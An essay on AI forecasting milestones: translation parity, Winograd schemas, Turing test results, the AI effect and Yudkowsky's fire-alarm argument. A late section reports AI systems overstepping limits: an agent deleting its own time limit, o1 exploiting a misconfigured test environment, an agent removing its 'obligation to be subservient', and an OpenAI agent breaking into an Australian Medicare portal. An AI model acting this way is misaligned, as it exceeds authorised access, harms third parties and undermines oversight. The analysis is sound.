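In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its neural system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges had scored machine and human translations one sentence at a time, and *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

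Within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the same system's output with human translations (*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, 2018). On accuracy, the translators showed no significant preference when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. On fluency, they preferred the human versions in both cases. A judge who sees only one sentence can't detect some errors, such as translating the same name differently in successive sentences.

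These results are compatible because Microsoft had met the standard it set, while Läubli and colleagues had shown that machine translation did not yet meet a slightly stricter one. A newspaper in 2018 could therefore have accurately reported either that machines now translated as well as people or that they did not.

General language models have since overtaken most systems built only to translate. In the 2024 round of the field's main annual competition, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems in nine of eleven language pairs. For the 2025 round, the organisers chose harder texts, had professionals judge passages of several paragraphs, and subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Models have been slower to match humans at literary translation. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, 2025) found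 that professional translators still preferred published human translations to the models' more literal versions. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, which newer ones have overtaken, so its measure of the remaining gap dates quickly.

### Was Bar-Hillel refuted?

Current language models translate "The box was in the pen" correctly, but that proves little, because linguists have discussed the sentence in print for more than sixty years and the models' training text surely includes some of that discussion. A fair test needs sentences that are new to the system.

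Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed such a test in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thought the Turing test encouraged "cheap tricks", Bawagan (2021) reports in Physics World. Levesque's questions are called Winograd schemas, after the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who devised the first example. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to say what "it" refers to. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so the reader has to know that a container must be larger than its contents, as Bar-Hillel's reader did with the box and the pen.

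At a contest in 2016 the best program answered 58% of such questions correctly, not far above guessing. By 2019 several language models had passed 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023), co-written by two people who had helped Levesque design the test, didn't conclude that machines now had common sense. Other researchers suspected that word associations gave away many of the answers. They collected about 44,000 new problems and filtered out those that could be solved this way. On the remaining problems the best program of 2019 scored 79%, against 94% for people, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. So even though the test gave a percentage score, programs passed it first in a weak form and then, largely, in a stronger one.

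Bar-Hillel correctly saw that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but he mistakenly thought nobody could supply it. When colleagues asked him why a system could not have this knowledge, he pictured an encyclopedia that someone would have to write. Training on enormous amounts of text gave systems a great deal of knowledge about boxes and pens without anyone listing it. Context also helped more than Bar-Hillel expected, as Weaver had believed it would, once systems could apply what they had learned from billions of other contexts to each new one. Researchers still dispute whether a model represents the sizes of objects or only the wording that usually goes with them. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the ability carries over to new sentences, and it largely does.

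Good translation is therefore a better milestone than chess, since narrow methods produced only weather bulletins and rough drafts. The systems that translated best could also answer questions and write computer code. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that tested it mainly on translation. Anyone following translation closely that year could have seen this advance, but it appeared as a gain of about two points on a technical score, and nobody had chosen such a gain as a warning sign.

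### Turing's test and Turing's forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that had a clearer meaning. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. This criterion compares two error rates and sets no fixed passing score.

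Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a prediction about the year 2000, not the test's pass mark. An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, so a machine could fulfil the forecast and still be correctly identified more often than not. People have often treated the forecast as the test, which makes the test much easier to pass.

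Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's own words into a question, roughly as a psychotherapist might. This simple method was enough for some users to credit the program with understanding, a tendency researchers still call the ELIZA effect.

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, had human judges assess chatbots. The organisers limited the first contest to party conversation because the programs were so weak. Later entrants learned to hide their programs' strengths as well as their weaknesses. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Kuki won five times, told Bawagan that he had to "dumb down" his program every year. If a judge asked for the population of Norway, an exact figure would have revealed that Kuki was a program, so he preferred it to pause, make some typing errors and give a vague guess.

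In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges in five-minute conversations at an event in London. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad grammar and ignorance. The organisers took 30% as the pass mark, following Turing's forecast, and announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had bet in 2002 that a machine would pass by 2029, did not claim to have won. He found Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

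Language models then passed easier versions of the test before harder ones. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who faced a bot identified it correctly only 60% of the time. In a later experiment, participants talked to one partner at a time and took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of cases. Tests in which interrogators compared a person and a machine directly were much harder for the models, and interrogators identified older language models in those tests more than 90% of the time.

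### The three-party experiment of 2025

The claim that AI has passed the standard version of the Turing test rests mainly on work by Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results on 31 March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer test.

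Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as interrogator and human witness. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B either a basic prompt or a persona prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and it included some recent news and details of the study. The persona prompt also told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA and, with only the basic prompt, the older GPT-4o. The percentages show how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

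| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators more often than the real people it competed against when it was given the persona, but lost nearly two games in three without it. Whether it passed the Turing test therefore depended on a few lines of instructions, and someone who tried other instructions could have accurately reported that it failed. Jones and Bergen reply, correctly, that every program needs instructions of some kind. They also concede that the real people might have done as well as the model if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

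Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and fifteen-minute conversations. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Interrogators identified GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%.

A machine passes here if interrogators do no better than chance, a result that a small or careless experiment is also likely to produce. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to guard against this, and interrogators reliably identified it, so they were paying at least some attention. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a less secure pass from a Finnish test, in which judges' final verdicts in 36 games were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who could really spot the machine 60% of the time would still get 17 or fewer right out of 33 decided games about one time in five.

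### One milestone, three dates

A forecaster who has promised to revise her view of AI on the day it passes the Turing test needs a rule for deciding when that has happened. The history contains at least three such rules.

| Rule | What the machine must do | First met |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | Keep average interrogators to 70% correct or less after five minutes | June 2014, by Eugene Goostman |
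| Standard three-party test | Keep them to chance level after five minutes, in direct comparison with a person | March 2025, by GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 |
| Kurzweil's bet | Fool at least two of three judges who interview each candidate for two hours, and rank as human as most of the real people | Still open in October 2025 |

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules of Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Each judge spends a total of eight hours with one computer and three people. To pass, the computer must convince a majority of them that it is human and rank level with or above at least two of the people when the judges rank all four. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) turned the bet into a formal question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, forecasters there put the chance of a pass before 2030 at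 85%.

Turing's forecast and the standard test give dates almost eleven years apart. If a machine wins the bet for Kurzweil in 2029, the strictest date will come fifteen years after the loosest. Even the standard test has two possible dates, because the journal published the study in May 2026, fourteen months after the preprint. UC San Diego then announced the study as the first evidence of its kind in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

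Small changes in a rule also change which machines pass. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 would have passed the 30% standard of 2014 without any persona. ELIZA, written in the 1960s, would have missed it by less than three percentage points among the online participants.

The loosest rule would have given the forecaster a false alarm, since Goostman's evasions had no use outside the contest. Under the strictest rule, she may still be waiting after the ability she should worry about has arrived. An online swindler needs a machine that can convince untrained strangers for a few minutes, and Jones and Bergen's evidence suggests that such machines existed by March 2025.

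Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in *Scientific American* in November 2025 that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test "barely made the news" (*Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). Scholars also disagreed about whether language models had passed and what passing would show. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think the models have passed and so show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who think they have not passed.

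### What the critics made of it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded to the 2025 result much as he had to Goostman in 2014. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he argued that fooling untrained people for a few minutes is a low bar, that a trained judge with hours to spend would do better, and that the test measures human gullibility rather than intelligence. The fifteen-minute replication partly addresses his complaint about time, but none of its judges were trained.

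Marcus added that without the persona prompt, ChatGPT lost to ELIZA. This is true of GPT-4o, which scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%, but not of GPT-4.5, which scored 36%. He still had some reason for the jibe, since GPT-4.5's lead without the persona was not statistically significant in either group.

In 2024, before the experiment, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a more general objection in the journal *Science*. She wrote that fluent language, "like playing chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges*. The comparison with chess is partly right, but unlike Deep Blue, the models that passed for people could also do other tasks, such as writing software and answering examination questions. Those abilities are evidence of generality whatever one thinks of the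 test.

The transcripts largely support both critics on what the test measures. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They usually explained their verdicts by citing style, conversational flow or personality. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a machine seems and is at most indirect evidence of intelligence.

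Passing the Turing test is more direct evidence of the ability to deceive. A model has to convince someone that it is human, and Jones and Bergen connect this with fraud and the spread of misinformation. Forecasters concerned about large-scale persuasion should take the 2025 result seriously, but it is of very little use for forecasting the risk from biological weapons.

Other researchers measure the gap between AI systems and people instead of looking for a single pass. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports how far 37 AI systems are from people on each of six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and estimating colours, based on 72,191 short tests. Such measurements suit an ability that develops gradually, but someone still has to decide how small a gap should prompt action.

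In January 2026, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, proposed keeping a pass-or-fail test but changing the task (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). A judge would design several days of work for a candidate, either a computer or a skilled professional, with a web browser and video-call software but no webcam. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls and give it feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as the professional. As in Turing's game, the judge can choose what to test, so developers can't prepare for a fixed set of questions.

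Ng mainly wants to deflate exaggerated claims about artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He says it would be a good thing if every system failed his test. But the test is also closer than a chat to the abilities that matter for risk, because a system that can do unfamiliar work for days on its own could also carry out a long and harmful plan. It is still unclear what counts as passing. Ng doesn't say how many kinds of work a system must master or how good the professional should be, and a machine that can replace a call-centre operator may be months or years away from replacing a lawyer.

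## Why a milestone loses its meaning once it is reached

Shannon suspected in 1950 that people might respond to a strong chess machine by narrowing their idea of thinking rather than accepting that the machine could think. Many did, and people reacted in much the same way when machines learned to translate, recognise speech and pass for human in a typed chat. This tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect.

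Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*. Other fields absorb AI's successes, which leaves AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Hofstadter popularised a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

Sometimes only the label changes, which need not affect a forecast. Reading printed text and recognising speech were central problems in AI before they became ordinary software, and during the field's lean years researchers sometimes avoided the term "artificial intelligence". The AI effect matters to forecasters when people change their minds about evidence. For example, someone might believe that a machine would need intelligence to win at chess, then decide after it wins that chess never required intelligence.

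### Three explanations

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, collected examples in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024). Besides chess and conversation, his list includes art, poetry, new mathematical proofs, predicting the shapes of proteins and getting people to fall in love. AI had managed all of these in some form by 2024, but always in a way that left room for doubt. For example, one program found new proofs, but only for certain kinds of question in one field. When Alexander studied philosophy in about 2004, many philosophers thought a computer would probably be conscious if it said it was without anyone programming it to. Language models without their developers' filters later said constantly that they were conscious, and people attributed this to imitation.

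Alexander considers three explanations, which have different consequences for a forecast. One is that the feat was easier to imitate than anyone expected, as ELIZA showed for small talk. If so, people are right to discount it, because its likelihood ratio was always lower than they thought.

People may instead be too proud to credit a machine with intelligence, whatever it does. In that case the discount is a bias, and a forecaster should keep the estimate she made before the machine succeeded.

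Or intelligence may always look unintelligent once people can see its parts, which turn out to be search, statistics or pattern matching. McDermott had argued much the same about Deep Blue. If this is right, a forecaster can't judge what a machine can do by how disappointing its mechanism seems, though she should still consider whether the mechanism is narrow.

Alexander accepts all three. He finds that a single advance tends to look like a mere trick, but that the critics look unfair when he considers many advances together. He leans towards thinking that researchers have broken intelligence down into unintelligent parts.

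### What reading about AI does to people's idea of humanity

Psychologists have tested something close to the explanation from pride. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo's victories, they soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the two psychologists listed 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities they thought people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

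Santoro and Monin then gave about 800 people one of two articles to read. Half read about "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half about the remarkable features of trees. Afterward, everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

The series consisted of five studies with 5,111 participants. Later studies tested whether people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and whether the effect came from thinking of something non-human in human terms. In one study, telling participants that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

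Monin called the rise a "bump", and it may have been small. An experiment with about 400 people in each group can usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small.

Santoro and Monin named their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the effect McCorduck described. Readers of the AI article rated the attributes that machines lack as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to rate the attributes humans share with machines, such as logic, as less essential, but the readers did not.

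The participants in these studies also didn't make forecasts, judge dangers or watch a machine reach a milestone they had chosen themselves. Someone can come to see love as more essential to humanity and still expect dangerous AI within five years. The studies are more useful as a clue to where new intuitive milestones come from. If people look for the essence of humanity in whatever machines can't yet do, they will now tend to propose tests of warmth, morality and relationships, whether or not these are related to how AI could cause harm.

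The data also come from the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, as Santoro and Monin note in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by news of AI's progress.

### When moving the goalposts is justified

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a good reason to discount many early AI successes. People are unsure how much intelligence each task requires and how easily a machine can use shortcuts to do it. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated most.

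Suppose people list ten feats that they believe require general intelligence, but two of them can be achieved without it. Machines that lack general intelligence will achieve those two first, so the first milestones reached will be the two worst on the list, and people will be right to dismiss them. If people then dismiss the other eight in the same way, they will be wrong, and their experience won't have warned them because their earlier dismissals were correct.

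A forecaster therefore needs some way to tell a good reason for discounting a feat from an excuse. Four questions help:

1. Did the critic give the reason before the machine succeeded? A reason found afterwards may still be true, but people can nearly always find one.
2. Does the reason concern what else the method can do? "It can only play chess" is a claim that anyone can check, whereas "it is only statistics" rules out no future ability.
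3. Would the same reason dismiss the next feat too, whatever it was? If so, the critic has stopped treating feats as evidence at all.
4. Has the critic also given up any reassurance she took from the machine's earlier failures?

People who dismiss a milestone once a machine reaches it often forget to revise the estimates they based on earlier failures. Suppose a forecaster lowered her estimate of some danger from 10% to 3% because machines could not do a certain task. A machine then does it, and she decides that the task was never relevant. She should now go back to 10%, because if the success is irrelevant, so were the failures. If she stays at 3%, she is counting only the evidence that favors a low estimate.

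Hofstadter's change of mind about chess does fairly well on these questions. He did not state his objection from the start, but he had stated it by the 1996 match, more than a year before Kasparov lost the rematch. He objected to the method, and his objection would not have applied to a program that could also do many other things. He does less well on the fourth question, because he continued for years to believe that thinking machines were very far off, although he could no longer cite human superiority at chess as evidence. He may have had other grounds for this belief.

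The language example is the Turing test, which some critics called too easy after GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025. Their complaint predates GPT-4.5. *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, argued against people who feared that the test was too easy, and Marcus objected to Goostman's supposed pass in 2014. Critics who say that the judges were untrained and had little time also leave room for a later success to count, since a machine could go on to fool trained judges for hours. Those who say that the machine merely imitates people have a weaker objection, because they could say the same of any conversation, essay or proof.

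The 2001 paper also shows how the fourth question can expose inconsistent reasoning. It treated machines' failure to fulfil Turing's forecast as evidence that human-level AI would not arrive soon. A reader who accepted this in 2001 could not consistently dismiss the 2025 pass as worthless evidence. If failing the test made human-level AI less likely to be near, passing it must make it more likely, though perhaps only slightly.

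People seldom record their reasons early enough for anyone to ask these questions. Yudkowsky once attended a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken before. One named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which several language models reached by 2019.

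### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Even forecasters who weigh a milestone correctly may hesitate to act on it in front of other people. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He meant that no event before AGI arrives will make it socially safe for everyone to treat the danger as real.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from an unusual view of what real fire alarms do. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He argues that this is because an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

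He then argues that signs of AGI will always resemble the smoke. After any impressive feat, someone can reasonably reply that it turned out to be easier than people thought, as happened with chess. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near if they could see how to build it with the tools they had, if they found their own work no longer difficult, or if they met a system that seemed clever in ways they could not explain. He thinks none of these will happen until AGI has practically arrived. The last condition reflects the AI effect, since researchers are rarely impressed by the parts of a system they know how to engineer.

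Yudkowsky concluded that people waiting for a clear signal will wait until it is too late, and that they should instead decide what to do based on the evidence they have.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky based his account of group behaviour on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while what looked like smoke came through a vent. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of them nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

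If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>, or about 98%, of groups. In fact, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

It is less certain why the groups stayed put. Yudkowsky thinks people feared looking panicky. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes a different account from the students who stayed. They said they had decided it wasn't a fire, and suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour, smog or even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They also said they had paid little attention to the others. Latané and Darley thought people are less likely to interpret something as dangerous when those around them look calm. The difference matters for AI because people held back by embarrassment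 need permission to act, while people who have misread the danger need better evidence.

Later research supports the general finding but shows it has limits. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) reviewed many studies in which people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect can almost disappear when the danger is plain. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which participants could help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people went to help if they were alone and 6% if they had company. When he was a large brute, 44% went to help if they were alone and 40% if they had company.

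Philpot and Liebst (2019) studied security-camera footage of real conflicts in public places in three countries. The more bystanders there were, the more likely someone was to step in. This is compatible with each bystander being less willing to help when others are present. For example, a person might help 75% of the time when alone but only 40% of the time in a group of three. If all three were equally willing and acted independently, at least one would help 78% of the time.

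These results weaken the idea that groups are generally paralysed, but they don't refute Yudkowsky, who expects the signs of AGI to stay ambiguous. The smoke and the skinny man were both ambiguous. If AI produced a danger as obvious as the large brute, many people would probably react, but Yudkowsky would answer that by then it would be too late.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that people often hold back when others are watching, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions,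 but left quickly when someone in a safety vest told them to go.

Grace therefore thinks the kind of event Yudkowsky describes hardly exists for any danger. People usually respond to danger gradually. Someone mentions a smell, someone else agrees, a third person goes to look, and each step makes the next less embarrassing. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it.

Her examples come from other risks. Scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence was strong, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. A few biologists raised concerns about combining DNA from different organisms, which led to the Asilomar conference despite opposition from colleagues. The bombing of Hiroshima may be the nearest thing to a universal alarm, yet Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United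 States bombed Nagasaki.

Grace also questions whether the smoke experiment reveals a bias. Three people who all doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more information than one person who does, so they may have more reason to stay. The smoke was harmless, so the groups who ignored it were, strictly speaking, correct, and people on their own may worry too much.

Grace's examples show that societies can act without a single convincing event, but not that they act in time, and she admits that the usual process isn't obviously good enough for AI. The ozone layer thinned over decades. If AI moves from ambiguous signs to serious harm within months, gradual persuasion may be too slow even if it works as she describes.

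The practical part of her reply is more useful for milestones. She points out that people install fire alarms and decide in advance what everyone should do when one rings. Writing an evacuation policy doesn't make someone look frightened, and neither does following it, since that is only obeying the rules. She recommends doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, persuading respected authorities to agree on what each would mean, and settling which precautions should follow. Individuals can also write down what would change their minds, which at least lets them notice if their standards slip. Committing beforehand also prevents much of the AI effect, because it leaves people less room to decide later that the feat never mattered.

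### Whether dangerous behaviour also becomes boring

Alexander extends the AI effect from intelligence to danger. He writes that in 2010 people could easily say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to its users, act against its creators' wishes, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done versions of all of these, and hardly anyone was frightened.

The two systems in his title had just done the last two. Sakana's "AI scientist", a program that ran computing experiments and wrote papers about them, removed a time limit from its own code. A critic, Jimmy Koppel, pointed out that the program worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so a "time ran out" error naturally led the model to delete the limit. Strawberry, which OpenAI released as o1, was taking a hacking test, but a mistake by the testers had made the file it was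 supposed to steal inaccessible. It exploited a badly configured part of the system to reach the file another way. OpenAI called this benign but also said it showed elements of power seeking.

Alexander found both explanations reasonable, and that worried him. Each incident has a dull cause when someone looks into it. He wrote that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", and imagined a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape and copy themselves, but treats this as one more problem for the cybersecurity staff.

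OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 provide a test. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six incidents on 16 September and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. In one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

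The incident that drew the strongest official reaction took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

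| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in the portal |
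| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach |

Alexander's claim that nothing will seem scary is false if taken literally, because the Medicare breach alarmed Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he expressed "extreme concern" and ordered a forensic investigation. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. It responded this way even though, as far as OpenAI could tell, the breach had not compromised any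 patient's privacy.

Some of the evidence does fit Alexander's prediction. OpenAI reported the breach as a "security vulnerability" to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and for days the agency's cybersecurity staff treated it much like any other flaw. Much of the official anger was also about the company's slowness. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious that OpenAI had taken months to tell them, a complaint they could also have made if a careless contractor had broken into the portal.

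News coverage of the other incidents varied. Fortune's headlines called the agents "rogue" in both September and October, so its language did not soften. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) used a much milder phrase, but also described the debate about AI safety as increasingly heated. A month is too short to show whether people are getting used to such incidents. A better test would compare the reaction to the Medicare breach with the reaction to a similar breach a few years later.

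In both 2024 and 2026, an OpenAI system that could not get data in the expected way exploited a weakness to get it. In 2024 the weakness was in OpenAI's own test, and the incident interested mainly specialists. In 2026 it was in a government's computer, and a prime minister raised the incident at the United Nations. Officials seem to have reacted to the victim more than to the behaviour. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to use misbehaviour in tests as an early warning, since tests can reveal it before anyone outside the company is affected.

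## What is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for machines

Agreeing on milestones in advance, as Grace recommends, helps only if the milestones are good. People usually pick a feat as a milestone because it is hard for a person. They then assume that a machine able to do it can also do most easier things, and perhaps other things about as hard. This assumption is reasonable when applied to people, and more than a century of mental testing supports it.

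### Why one test predicts another in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 if scores on one test don't help predict scores on another and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

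A correlation gives a simple forecast if both scores are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread around the average:

expected score on the second test = correlation × score on the first test

Suppose the correlation between two tests is 0.6 and someone scores three standard deviations above average on the first. Her expected score on the second is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 96% of people. The forecast is lower than 3 because an extreme score usually partly reflects luck or a talent that only one test measures. Actual scores vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8. About two-thirds of people with her first score will score between 1.0 and 2.6 standard deviations above average on the second, and only about one in eighty will score below average.

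The correlation between human abilities describes a population. People have similar brains and learn many of the same things growing up, so abilities that go together in one group usually go together in the next. Psychologists disagree about whether this comes from a single underlying capacity or many overlapping ones, but either way, the correlation can be used to forecast the abilities of a new member of the same population.

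A person who plays chess well can also do many other things, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Before inferring one ability from another in a machine, a forecaster needs evidence that the two go together in machines of that kind.

### A common factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the difference between models, as it does in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten tests, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

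Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between models' scores on tests from different categories and 0.79 between their scores on tests from the same category. At 0.68, a model three standard deviations above average in one category should be about two above average in another. For tasks that consist mostly of text, skill at one is therefore some evidence of skill at another. For example, a model that answers science questions unusually well will probably also program unusually well.

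Some of this correlation arises only because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. For 19 models with scores on the same five tests, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, and still accounted for 77% after he subtracted each test's improvement over time. The factor was weaker among models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. That group contained only four models, so the decline may be due to chance.

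Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Ilić found one, while another team found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It links such conflicts to the difficulty of choosing tests that cover everything relevant.

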